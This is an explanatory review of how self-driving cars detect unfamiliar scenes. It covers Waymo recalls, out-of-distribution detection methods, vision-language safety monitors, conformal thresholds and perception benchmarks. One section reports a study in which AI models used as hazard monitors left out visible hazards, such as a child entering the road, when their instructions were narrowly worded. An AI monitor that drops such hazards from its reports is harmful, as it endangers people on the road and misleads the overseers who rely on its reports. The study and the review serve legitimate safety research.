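On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car without passengers hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to the software, which wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the tow truck and the pickup persistently pointed in different directions.

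Until that day, the scenario was hazardous and presumably unknown to Waymo's engineers. The second car was running the same software as the first, so the first collision did not prevent the second. Once the engineers had found the cause, the scenario was known and hazardous, with a triggering condition (the persistent mismatch in direction) and a functional insufficiency (in predicting motion). Waymo began to install a fix on 20 December and finished on 12 January, 32 days after the collisions. During the installation period, the same tow would have been hazardous for cars without the fix and, if the fix worked, harmless for cars that had it.

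How much the engineers learned depends on how broadly they described the scenario. If the fix covers any vehicle that moves in a direction other than the one it points in, rather than only pickups facing backwards behind tow trucks, it should also help with a car sliding sideways on ice. Waymo does not give the scope of the fix in its account.

A well-understood setting can also become anomalous again. When e-scooters first appeared in cities, new situations began to occur on streets that engineers had already analysed thoroughly. Rahmani and colleagues report that some researchers therefore added "novel" to the definition of an edge case, because a new situation may not stay rare.

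### Anomalous for which car?

Whether a situation is anomalous depends first on the model. Under the definition that Schmidt and colleagues use, fog stops being a corner case for a network once its developers add enough foggy scenes to the training data. The same fog can therefore be anomalous for one car and ordinary for the car beside it, and a software update can change whether it is anomalous for either car.

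Whether a situation is anomalous also depends on the operational design domain (ODD). Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour traffic jam as an anomaly because it contains known objects in unusual numbers. Schmidt and colleagues reply that the existing Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operated only in traffic jams. For such a system, an open road at 120 km/h is the anomaly, and the system should refuse to drive there.

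Whether a situation counts as anomalous also depends on the driving task. Breitenstein and colleagues adopt an early definition that requires "a non-predictable relevant object/class in a relevant location". A bear in a field beside the motorway is as unfamiliar to the network as a bear in the lane, but only the bear in the lane changes what the car has to do. A detector that flags both equally would cause many unnecessary stops.

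A situation can also be anomalous for the driving task when perception has worked. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator. The car lacked an adequate response to the water, so a better flood detector would not have fixed the problem.

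*What's Really Different with AI* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty that comes from the open world from uncertainty that comes from machine learning. The first kind arises because developers cannot foresee every situation, and it would remain even if programmers had written all the software by hand. The second kind arises from problems such as gaps in the training data or outputs that change sharply after a tiny change in the input. For example, someone has to decide what a car should do at the edge of a flood whatever technology it uses, but a network's failure to detect the water is a problem specific to machine learning.

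### The heavy tail

According to the heavy-tail argument, these situations are common when taken together because there are so many different kinds, though each may be so rare that fixing it hardly seems worth the effort. Much of the variety comes from combinations. Ten features of a scene with five possible values each give 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations, even if every value is ordinary. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) likewise attributes the problem to the rarity of dangerous events in an environment with very many dimensions.

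Small differences in how familiar elements are combined can require opposite behaviour. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. In the first case, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and then go, but in the second it has to wait until the worker turns the sign round.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, supposes that a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles and that its developers test it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the developers see each kind about ten times and can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, they see only about 1% of them. After they fix those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

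More generally, if kind i occurs λᵢ times per mile and developers perfectly fix every kind they have seen, the expected rate of surprises after T miles is Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢT). The table shows the resulting distance between surprises, including a third case in which half of the surprises come from common kinds and half from rare ones.

| Miles driven | 100 common kinds | 100,000 rare kinds | 50 common and 50,000 rare kinds |
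|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 22 billion | 1.01 million | 2.02 million |
| 10 billion | Practically unlimited | 1.11 million | 2.21 million |
| 100 billion | Practically unlimited | 2.72 million | 5.44 million |

In the mixed case, rapid early progress is misleading. The first billion miles double the distance between surprises, but the next nine billion increase it by only about 9%. In most years, a fleet that drives two million miles a week would encounter none of the 100,000 rare kinds of surprise more than once. It would need about 2,200 years to see 90% of those kinds. A fleet a hundred times larger would need 22 years, and would encounter 200 surprises a week while it learned.

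These numbers are invented, and the argument does not establish which column real roads resemble. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns* calls the distribution only "potentially" heavy-tailed. Later progress may still be possible, but the argument shows that early progress is poor evidence of it.

Fixing cases one by one works only if most of the risk comes from kinds of cases common enough to appear in time. Risk depends on severity as well as frequency, so a long tail of rare cases would be tolerable if they caused scraped bumpers rather than deaths.

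Alternatively, each fix would have to cover many related kinds. If every fix in Koopman's second case covered 100 kinds, the 100,000 would shrink to 1,000 groups, each occurring once per billion miles. Ten billion miles of driving would then give the result the table shows for a billion miles with the common kinds. This is probably the best reply to the heavy-tail argument, because networks generalise. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns* notes that a rare case isn't always difficult, even if it never came up during development. For example, a network may well recognise the child in the dinosaur costume as a person.

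The fixes would also have to work reliably. Koopman cites a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo recalled its cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into those zones. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports another recall in November 2026 over closed freeway lanes. The second recall might mean that an earlier fix failed, or that "closed freeway" covers many kinds of situation that need separate fixes. Either would slow progress, as would new kinds of situation appearing faster than engineers can deal with the old ones.

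Finally, developers would have to notice surprises that cause no harm. A car that misreads a closed lane on an empty road at night causes no crash and perhaps no report, so the same error can happen again when the road is busier. Koopman wants operators to fix a problem the first time it occurs instead of waiting for an embarrassing news story.

Koopman doubts that companies can catch enough cases this way in the foreseeable future, and expects them to keep relying on remote assistants for the rest. An assistant can handle situations no engineer foresaw, so it matters less how many kinds of situation there are. But the car has to request help, and Koopman warns that machine-learned systems tend to be overconfident in exactly these cases.

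## How can a car tell that a scene is unlike its training data?

A car cannot compare a new scene directly with its training data, because a trained network stores numerical weights, not the training images. Engineers therefore add a detector for out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning input that is unlikely under the distribution that produced the training data. The detector scores each image, or each part of it, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

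Some detectors are built into the perception network and others run beside it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that a built-in detector is efficient but depends closely on the network it is supposed to check. A separate detector provides an independent check but requires more computation.

### Softmax confidence and energy

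A network that classifies objects outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities that add up to one, pᵢ = e^(fᵢ) / Σ e^(fⱼ). In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed treating a low value for the largest of these probabilities as a sign of an anomaly. This method remains the standard baseline.

Softmax has a weakness here because it compares the known classes only with each other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has learned only to tell trucks from cars. If a dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars, the network may label it a truck with high confidence.

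Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses the same logits but keeps their overall level:

E = −T log Σ e^(fᵢ/T)

T is a setting called the temperature, which is 1 in the example below. Low energy indicates a familiar input. Suppose a network with three classes produces these logits for two objects:

| | Ordinary truck | Unfamiliar object |
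|---|---|---|
| Logits | 8, 1, 0 | 3, −4, −5 |
| Σ e^(fᵢ) | 2,984.7 | 20.1 |
| Top softmax probability | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Energy | −8.0 | −3.0 |

Every logit in the right-hand column is 5 lower. Softmax cancels that difference, because lowering every logit by 5 divides both the top and the bottom of the fraction by e⁵, but the energy rises by 5. A detector that flags any energy above −5 would catch the unfamiliar object. Liu and colleagues show the same effect in a real network trained to recognise animals and vehicles. A familiar picture and a picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

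Ordinary training lowers the energy of pictures in the training set but does not raise the energy of pictures outside it. An unfamiliar object that strongly resembles a known class can therefore have low energy too. When Li and colleagues tested logit-based detectors on pictures of striped textures, all of them did about as well as guessing. The opposite error also occurs, because a network's output can be uncertain even for a familiar object. A person pushing a bicycle, for example, may fall halfway between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" without being unusual.

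*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes several variants, including one that uses the largest logit without the softmax step. These older scores perform poorly on street scenes. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) found that energy was no better than chance at separating ordinary city images from images with obstacles on the road.

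### Distance in feature space

Just before the logits, the network represents each input as a list of features, often several hundred numbers. Inputs of the same class tend to form a cluster. The Mahalanobis method calculates the centre μ of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around the centres. For an input with features z, the score is the distance to the nearest class:

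d² = min over classes of (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix rescales each direction by how much familiar examples vary along it. Suppose trucks vary with a standard deviation of 3 along a first feature and 0.5 along a second. An object 3 units from the centre along the first feature has a distance of 3/3 = 1, which is ordinary. An object only 2 units away along the second has a distance of 2/0.5 = 4 and is probably an anomaly.

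This works best if the clusters are roughly bell-shaped. The nearest-neighbour method does not assume this shape. It stores the features of training examples and measures the distance from the new input's features to those of, say, the tenth-closest example. It needs more memory and must search the stored examples for every input.

Both methods fail if the network has never learned the features that distinguish a new object from its training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features it extracted from dogs largely overlapped with those from cats, because training had not required it to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis method scored 0.537 at detecting the dogs as unfamiliar, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

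Irrelevant features also obscure useful ones. When the researchers kept only the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures, the score on that scale rose by more than 0.1 on average. But they needed examples of the anomalies to choose those directions, and directions that helped detect one kind of anomaly made other kinds harder to detect. A developer therefore can't choose them in advance without knowing which anomalies the car will meet.

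### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. The networks should agree on scenes for which the training data determined the answer, and may differ on others. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network by running it many times, with a random selection of its units switched off each time.

Disagreement between the networks is the useful signal, and a standard formula separates it from ordinary ambiguity. The entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions plus the disagreement between them. Suppose two networks classify a dark patch ahead as either a truck or a shadow. If both give 50% to each, the average is 50:50, with an entropy of one bit. Each individual prediction also has an entropy of one bit, so the disagreement is zero. If one network gives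 100% to "truck" and the other gives 100% to "shadow", the average is again 50:50, but the individual predictions have zero entropy, so the disagreement is one bit.

Networks that learn from the same data can also share the same gaps. If no animal appeared in the training data, all of them may label a deer as a cyclist. Li and colleagues add a deeper objection. As familiar data accumulate, the range of plausible networks narrows and disagreement shrinks, although the number of unfamiliar things in the world stays the same. In their experiment with three classes, more training data made detection worse, until it was close to that of a single network. Disagreement shows how much the answer still depends on having seen too few familiar examples, which is a different matter from whether the input is foreign. (Disagreement between a camera and a lidar is a separate check, since the two fail for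 different physical reasons.)

An ensemble of five full networks also needs about five times the computation of one network. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles and dropout suitable for testing before release and for less critical systems, but not for most safety-critical use while the system is running.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder compresses a picture into a short code and then rebuilds the picture from it. If it was trained only on pictures of ordinary roads, it should rebuild those well and others badly. A large difference between the original and the rebuilt picture, often measured as the mean squared difference between their pixels, therefore suggests that the scene is unlike the training data.

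*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier methods that apply related ideas to obstacles. Image Resynthesis and SynBoost regenerate the entire image, while JSR-Net rebuilds only the drivable surface. A box dropped on the road then shows up where the rebuilt image has tarmac and the camera image does not. These methods tend to need too much computation to run in real time.

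Complex or repetitive textures, such as cobbles or foliage, can be hard to reconstruct and cause false alarms. The model may reconstruct a plain grey object on a grey road so well that the object goes undetected. According to Hodge and colleagues, reconstruction error is also less accurate for inputs near the edge of the familiar range, though adding a Mahalanobis distance calculated on the compressed code helps.

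Other generative models estimate the probability density p(x) of a picture, but a low density does not by itself make an input likely to be an anomaly. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement that follows a bell curve centred on 0 for familiar inputs and on 2 for anomalies, both with a standard deviation of 1. Readings of −2 and +2 have the same density under the familiar curve, so even a perfect model of familiar data gives them the same score. But +2 is about 7.4 times as likely under the anomalous curve as under the familiar one, whereas −2 is only about 0.0025 times as likely. Separating the two readings requires some idea of what anomalies look like.

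### Training on sample outliers

In outlier exposure, developers add a second collection of pictures that belong to none of the known classes and train the network to give every class equal probability for each of them. They minimise the usual classification error on familiar pictures plus α times the error on the outliers, where α sets how much the outliers count. Liu and colleagues devised a version that uses energy and penalises familiar pictures whose energy is too high and outliers whose energy is too low. For street scenes, the outliers typically come from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

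The method works best on anomalies that resemble the samples. In one test, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then handled bottles and cans correctly, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes it had learned to recognise. A car trained with sofas and suitcases as examples of anomalies might detect an armchair but miss an animal that looks a little like a pedestrian.

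In the same researchers' tests on small photographs, outlier exposure also cut recognition accuracy on altered but still recognisable pictures by more than 10%. In a car, that loss would outweigh the benefit, because recognising a pedestrian in fog matters more than flagging the fog as unfamiliar.

### Finding unknown obstacles pixel by pixel

An alarm for the whole image doesn't show where the strange object is, so the planner can't distinguish an object in the lane from one on a balcony. Per-pixel methods locate the object by building on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. The simplest methods compute a score, such as energy or the largest logit, for each pixel separately. In mask-based methods, the network proposes regions and a class for each, and a pixel counts as anomalous when no region of a known class covers it.

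PixOOD, a recent method, combines a large pretrained model with distances to stored examples. De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe how it scores a picture:

1. DINOv2, a vision model that learned general features from a very large collection of images, converts each patch of 14 × 14 pixels into a list of features.
2. For each known class, a small network calculates a logit, and the detector measures the distance to the nearest of 1,000 stored prototypes of that class.
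3. The detector compares this pair of numbers with the pairs that ordinary patches of the class produce. The result, F, is the fraction of ordinary patches that fit the class no better than the new one.
4. The anomaly score is 1 minus the highest F for any class.

Suppose a patch shows part of a lost pallet. Only 3% of ordinary road patches fit "road" as poorly as this one does, and it fits every other class even less well. Its anomaly score is then 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. PixOOD needs no sample anomalies, so developers can adapt it to a new setting using only ordinary pictures.

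Speed used to be an obstacle because the original software took 240 milliseconds per picture on a computer small enough for a vehicle. A car at 100 km/h travels 6.7 metres in that time. De Martino and colleagues cut this to 13 milliseconds, or 0.4 metres, mostly by moving a slow step to the graphics processor and using less precise arithmetic. The times exclude loading the picture and apply to pictures reduced to 640 pixels across. If the original camera image is 2,048 pixels wide, each patch covers about 45 × 45 of the original pixels. *Vision and Language* (2026) reports that in COOOL, a collection of dashcam videos of unusual hazards, many hazards measure less than 50 × 50 pixels when a driver begins to react. A hazard of that size could occupy little more than one patch.

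PixOOD's main weakness is that it raises false alarms outside the road. Standard tests ignore sky, buildings and vegetation. When de Martino and colleagues included them, false alarms in these areas cut PixOOD's average precision from 87% to below 1%. A car can restrict the detector to the road surface, but it then relies on perception to find the road correctly, and the detector doesn't check the verge, where a deer may be about to leap out.

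### Comparison with stored scenes

Since about 2025, researchers have increasingly used large pretrained vision models to assess whole scenes as well. These models have learned many more distinctions than a network trained on only 19 classes of street object, so they are less likely to lack the features needed to tell a dog from a cat.

Keser and colleagues passed ordinary city images through several such models and stored the resulting features. Their simplest detector averages these features into one prototype and measures the cosine of the angle between the prototype and the features of a new image. A value near 1 means the image is familiar. Because a single average describes varied data crudely, they also fitted combinations of bell curves and a normalising flow, a network that learns a reversible mapping from the complicated distribution of features to a simple bell curve. The flow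 gave the best results when they paired it with Grounding DINO, a model trained to find objects from text descriptions. The monitor needs no access to the perception network, which helps carmakers that buy their perception software from a supplier.

Detection works much better for strong changes than for mild ones. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the best combination caught all images with dense artificial fog but missed 36% of those with light fog. It also caught every image with artificial raindrops on the lens but missed 35% of real rainy scenes. Missing light fog may do little harm if perception still works in it, but missing real rain is more worrying because wet roads lengthen braking distances even when the camera image is clear.

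A detector can also score highly by recognising a different camera or city instead of a hazard. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) trained an older kind of detector to separate clean roads from damaged ones. It did so almost perfectly, but the two sets of pictures came from different sources, and the researchers concluded that it had learned to tell the sources apart. Some of Keser and colleagues' results may have the same problem, because many of their ordinary and unusual images also came from different datasets.

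Unfamiliarity is only loosely related to error. Keser and colleagues used their monitor to rank images from Indian roads by how familiar they were to a network trained on European ones. When they kept only the most familiar quarter of the images, a standard measure of labelling accuracy rose from 43.6 to 49.4. The monitor does pick out images that are harder for perception, but a gain of about six points is small for discarding three quarters of the images.

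Larger models reduce the problem of missing features without removing it. Li and colleagues tested how well any method could do with a given set of features by training a classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, which gave it information no real detector would have. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, this classifier fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect score on a difficult test.

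### Detectors that use words

Models such as CLIP learn from captioned pictures to give a picture and its matching text similar features. This lets developers using open-vocabulary detection specify new objects in words instead of collecting training pictures of them. If a region of the image matches "mattress" or "loose horse" better than the name of any ordinary road object, the system can flag it. Hodge and colleagues cite research in which CLIP detected unfamiliar pictures with over 90% accuracy, given only the names of the unfamiliar classes.

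However, somebody has to supply those names, and the model may match an unlisted object to the wrong one. Such models can also lose accuracy sharply with slight noise or a small change in conditions. A list of words is never complete, but it is useful because it extends the range of known objects with much less effort than new training data would.

Describing a scene in words avoids the need for a fixed list. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) adapts a method by Sinha and colleagues to ships. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, writes one sentence about the objects and hazards that matter for navigation. A second model converts the sentence into numbers, and the detector compares them with the numbers for stored sentences about normal scenes. A car could use the same procedure. The description makes explicit meaning that is hard to detect from pixels. For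 example, "traffic lights lying on a lorry" is an odd sentence, although lorries and traffic lights are both common. But the detector misses anything the sentence omits.

A vision-language model can also judge the scene directly. Runwal and colleagues propose an observer that runs beside the main driving software once or twice a second, labels the scene "normal" or "anomaly", and hands control to a fail-safe system if necessary. They cut the time per check from about 25 seconds to about half a second on a powerful desktop graphics card by compressing the model's weights to four bits each and speeding up its calculations.

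They consider a half-second delay acceptable because anomalies of meaning usually develop over seconds. This is reasonable for a flooded street visible from far away, but not for the stopped truck that appears when a van changes lanes. If the truck appears just after one check begins and the next starts a second later, the result arrives 1.5 seconds after the truck came into view. A car at 100 km/h travels 42 metres in that time, almost half of the 91 metres it needs to stop. Compressing the model can also make it miss anomalies. With another four-bit format, it did well on single pictures but caught only 10.6% of anomalies on video.

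*LSRE* (2025) adds that vision-language monitors lack strict guarantees on how long a check takes, and that many assess single images without following events over time. *Vision and Language* describes a setup in which a language model gives occasional guidance while a faster planner keeps driving. The planner doesn't have to wait for the language model, but the warning doesn't arrive any sooner.

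*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether the car responds correctly to the scene. A picture of a stop sign on a billboard is strange but harmless if the car drives past it, and dangerous if the car brakes hard. The model watches a short video that ends before the outcome, decides which action would be right (continue, slow, stop or wait), and then compares it with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the same model without these separate steps.

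In a closely related version, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 cases in which the car failed to react to a real hazard, which is the more dangerous error. The rule for comparison also treats "continue" and "slow" as equivalent, so the monitor would not flag a car that should have slowed down and did not. The median delay was 46.9 seconds on a data-centre processor, and a car at 100 km/h covers 1.3 kilometres in that time. The monitor is therefore too slow to use while driving, but it could help engineers search recorded drives for errors that caused no crash.

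### Hazards outside the assigned task

The wording of an instruction can also create a blind spot. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested whether models omit a hazard they can otherwise report when their instruction concerns something else. The term refers to inattentional blindness in people, as when viewers counting basketball passes missed a person in a gorilla suit.

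The driving part of the study used 36 written scenarios, each with a vehicle ahead and a separate hazard, such as a child entering the road. When Shin asked for all hazards, the four models reported the separate hazard almost every time. When asked to report the status of the vehicle ahead, they mentioned the hazard in 58% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. When asked to report only that vehicle, they mentioned the hazard in 8% to 33% of cases.

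The models may just have been following instructions, particularly in the last case, but Shin replies that the people who missed the gorilla were too. That reply is fair for a safety monitor, because the pedestrian is in equal danger whatever the reason for the omission. The evidence for driving is limited, though, because the scenarios were text. They did not test whether a model would notice the child in a camera image, and they do not show that an ordinary object detector behaves this way. Shin also found omissions with pictures, but these were chest images with a star or disc pasted on, and the models had been asked to count ribs.

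The effect was stronger in the medical scenarios and varied more with the model's developer than with its size. Claude Opus 4.8 still reported most hazards under narrow instructions. In 24 medical scenarios, a second model with an open instruction to look for omissions recovered every finding the first had left out. It also raised a false alert in 3 of 24 scenarios without a hazard.

An observer in a car should therefore answer an open question, separate from any narrow task such as tracking the vehicle ahead. Runwal and colleagues improved one of their prompts by listing types of road damage, such as potholes and cracks. But Shin's findings suggest that such a list might make the model less likely to react to a child beside the pothole, though nobody has tested this.

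### Setting the threshold

Developers usually set the threshold on familiar data. For example, they score 1,000 ordinary scenes and place the threshold so that 950 pass. This sets the false alarm rate on similar scenes at 5%, which is far too high for a car that checks several pictures a second. The method does not control the share of anomalies that the detector misses, because that share depends on anomalies the developers have not collected.

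An unfamiliar scene need not be dangerous, as Hodge and colleagues also stress, so the right threshold for an alarm depends on what the alarm makes the car do. An alarm that makes the car slow down slightly can be much more sensitive than one that makes it stop in its lane.

Conformal methods set the alarm threshold so that the false-alarm rate is guaranteed to stay at or below a chosen level α. Developers take n ordinary scenes that they did not use for training, sort their anomaly scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 scenes and α = 1%, this is the 990th score. A new ordinary scene is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks among the others, and only the top ten ranks cause an alarm, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%. Fifty scenes are too few for a 1% guarantee because the formula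 gives position 51, which does not exist.

The guarantee holds for any network and any score, however poor. Even a detector that produced random numbers would satisfy it, but would miss 99% of anomalies. The guarantee also limits only the average false alarm rate. If a tenth of driving takes place at night, a detector that raises false alarms in 10% of night scenes and no daytime scenes still meets the 1% limit.

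The proof assumes that the new scene and the stored ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Consecutive video frames break this assumption because they are nearly identical. Developers learn little more from a thousand frames of one drive than from a single scene, so they should take scenes from many separate drives. A change in conditions also breaks the assumption. If the stored scenes come from summer and the car drives in November, low sun and wet leaves may raise the scores of ordinary scenes and push the false-alarm rate far above 1%.

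The same mathematics can also produce sets of labels for perception. Instead of "shadow", the system outputs "shadow or truck", with a guarantee that the set contains the correct label in, for example, 95% of cases. A planner could then brake whenever the set includes "truck". This use is the more dangerous of the two if conditions shift, because the system may give no sign that the guarantee no longer holds. In glare that the stored scenes did not include, the set may omit the truck much more than 5% of the time while the system still displays 95%. Developers can give more weight to stored scenes that resemble the new conditions, but for the guarantee to hold, they need stored examples of each kind of scene and must know how much more common it has become.

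## How well do perception and its anomaly detectors perform in tests?

An object detector that recognises almost every stop sign can still be unsafe if it recognises some of them too late to brake. Tests of perception therefore need to measure how far away the detector recognises objects, as well as how accurately. Tests of anomaly detectors need to account for how rare anomalies are, because a detector with excellent scores may still raise thousands of false alarms for each real anomaly.

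### A stop sign in bad weather

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, tested how weather, light and obstructions affect the distance at which perception recognises a stop sign. In the CARLA driving simulator, they sent a car towards the sign at 30 mph and ran five detectors on its camera images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR. All five were pretrained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

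At each distance, the researchers set any confidence below 0.2 to zero and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five values. To pass, the mean had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and then stay at or above that level. The test is strict because the group fails if one detector misses the sign and the other four have a confidence of 0.9, which gives a mean of 0.72. The standard deviation measures how much the detectors disagree, and the researchers used it as a rough substitute for uncertainty.

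The stopping distance in metres is sr/3.6 + s²/(250f), where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. At 30 mph (48.3 km/h) with a reaction time of one second, it works out as follows:

| | Dry asphalt (f = 0.75) | Wet asphalt (f = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction distance | 13.41 m | 13.41 m |
| Braking distance | 12.43 m | 37.31 m |
| Stopping distance | 25.84 m | 50.72 m |

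A friction of 0.25 is pessimistic for a road that is only wet. At 0.5, the car would need about 32 metres to stop. But the researchers used a dry-road distance of 25.55 metres in the simulations, even in heavy rain, so detectors that narrowly passed in the rain might have been too late on a real wet road.

Researchers ran 972 scenarios that combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, then another 1,056 with harsher weather and more obstructions. The group of detectors passed a large share of them. Fog and a low sun reduced performance the most, which the researchers attribute to dim light. The lowest sun in the first round was 10 degrees below the horizon, so "low sun" meant night, yet the researchers describe a later test with the sun at that angle as severe glare. Their results are therefore better evidence about darkness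 than about the glare that hid the stopped truck.

Obstructions delayed detection even in clear daylight. When a parked ambulance covered part of the sign, the mean confidence was almost zero at 25.55 metres and passed 0.75 only within 13.55 metres. A car that began to react there would stop about 12 metres beyond the sign. With the same ambulance at night in heavy rain, the mean rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres and fell to 0.55 three metres later. A planner that responds to each frame separately might start braking and then release the brake. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so these results don't measure how often detection fails.

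Disagreement between the detectors was often a useful warning, but a monitor that checked only for disagreement would have raised no alarm when they all failed together. In one clear-weather test with an altered sign, their mean score fell from 0.65 to 0.15 as the car approached, and the standard deviation shrank because all the detectors were now missing the sign. On a real road, with a person standing partly in front of the sign, all five detectors also missed it until the test car, approaching at 25 mph, was about 19 metres away, which was roughly its stopping distance. They reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres.

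In a slower run at 10 mph, the mean passed 0.75 at 28 metres, fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres and recovered at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. These two runs only broadly support the simulations. CARLA's images are not photorealistic, its weather is simplified and its cameras produce no motion blur. The detectors were also general-purpose models used to detect one type of object, whereas a robotaxi might already have the sign on its map. The study is better evidence of which conditions harm detection than of how far away a commercial car would recognise a sign.

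### The range at which detection stays stable

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, measure the greatest distance at which a detector remains reliable. For each image, they multiply the detector's confidence by the overlap between its box and the correct one (their shared area divided by the total area they cover). They then fit a curve to the mean of this score at each distance and estimate how widely individual scores vary around it. The variation can differ from one stretch of road to another, so they look for the distances at which it changes. If y is the score, the Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is the greatest distance at which

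P(y > y*) > p*

where y* is the required quality and p* the required probability. Suppose that at 80 metres the mean score is 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The probability that a score exceeds 0.5 is then about 69%. Detection at 80 metres is reliable if p* is 50%, but not if p* is 90%, which would require a mean of about 0.63. Jiang and colleagues also average the PCD over many choices of y* and p*, so that the result does not depend on one pair of thresholds.

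To test the measure, the researchers recorded a dataset called SensorRainFall on a track in Virginia where towers produce artificial rain. Its 1,231 images show a red car and a pedestrian dummy at distances from 4 to about 250 metres. The table gives average PCDs in metres for some of the detectors, none of which had extra training on these images.

| Target and detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night with streetlights |
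|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Car, Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| Car, GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |
| Pedestrian, GLIP | 27.4 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 13.6 |

Deformable DETR had the longest detection range for the car on a clear day and the shortest on a rainy night, so rankings in good weather can be poor predictors of rankings in bad weather. The dataset contains no dry night, so the effects of darkness and rain cannot be separated. GLIP's detection range for the pedestrian increased in daytime rain. The tests used one dummy on one track, so such differences may partly be chance.

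An average PCD includes very demanding thresholds, so a car may first detect an object from much farther away than this average. It also doesn't count false alarms, because the researchers kept each model's highest-scoring box for the target, however low its confidence. But it reflects instability that the usual accuracy scores don't. On the rainy night, the DyHead detector had the best accuracy scores for the car, yet its average PCD was only 21.5 metres, because its detection scores were lower and fluctuated more than GLIP's.

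Whether a given range is safe depends on the braking distance. The table below shows the highest speed at which a car can stop within its reliable range, found by solving the NIST researchers' formula for speed and assuming a one-second reaction time.

| Reliable range | Road | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | Dry (f = 0.75) | 64 km/h |
| 40 m | Wet (f = 0.25) | 42 km/h |
| 25 m | Wet (f = 0.25) | 32 km/h |

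Rain lengthens the braking distance and can also shorten the range of perception. Each effect lowers the safe speed, so a car that slows down for only one of them will still be too fast when both occur.

### Scores on anomaly benchmarks

Recall is the share of anomalous points (pixels or lidar returns) that a detector flags, the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary points that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged points that are anomalous. Researchers usually report three numbers:

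- *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous point scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%.
- *Average precision (AP)* is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Guessing gives the share of points that are anomalous, which may be far below 1%.
- *The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95)* is the share of ordinary points that the detector flags once its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

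Different performance metrics can give very different impressions of the same detector. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tested its detector on STU, a benchmark of unexpected objects recorded with lidar and cameras. Of 193.9 million lidar points, 87,499 (about one in 2,200) were anomalous.

| Detector | Sensors | AUROC | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | Lidar | 95.05% | 27.54% | 34.85% |
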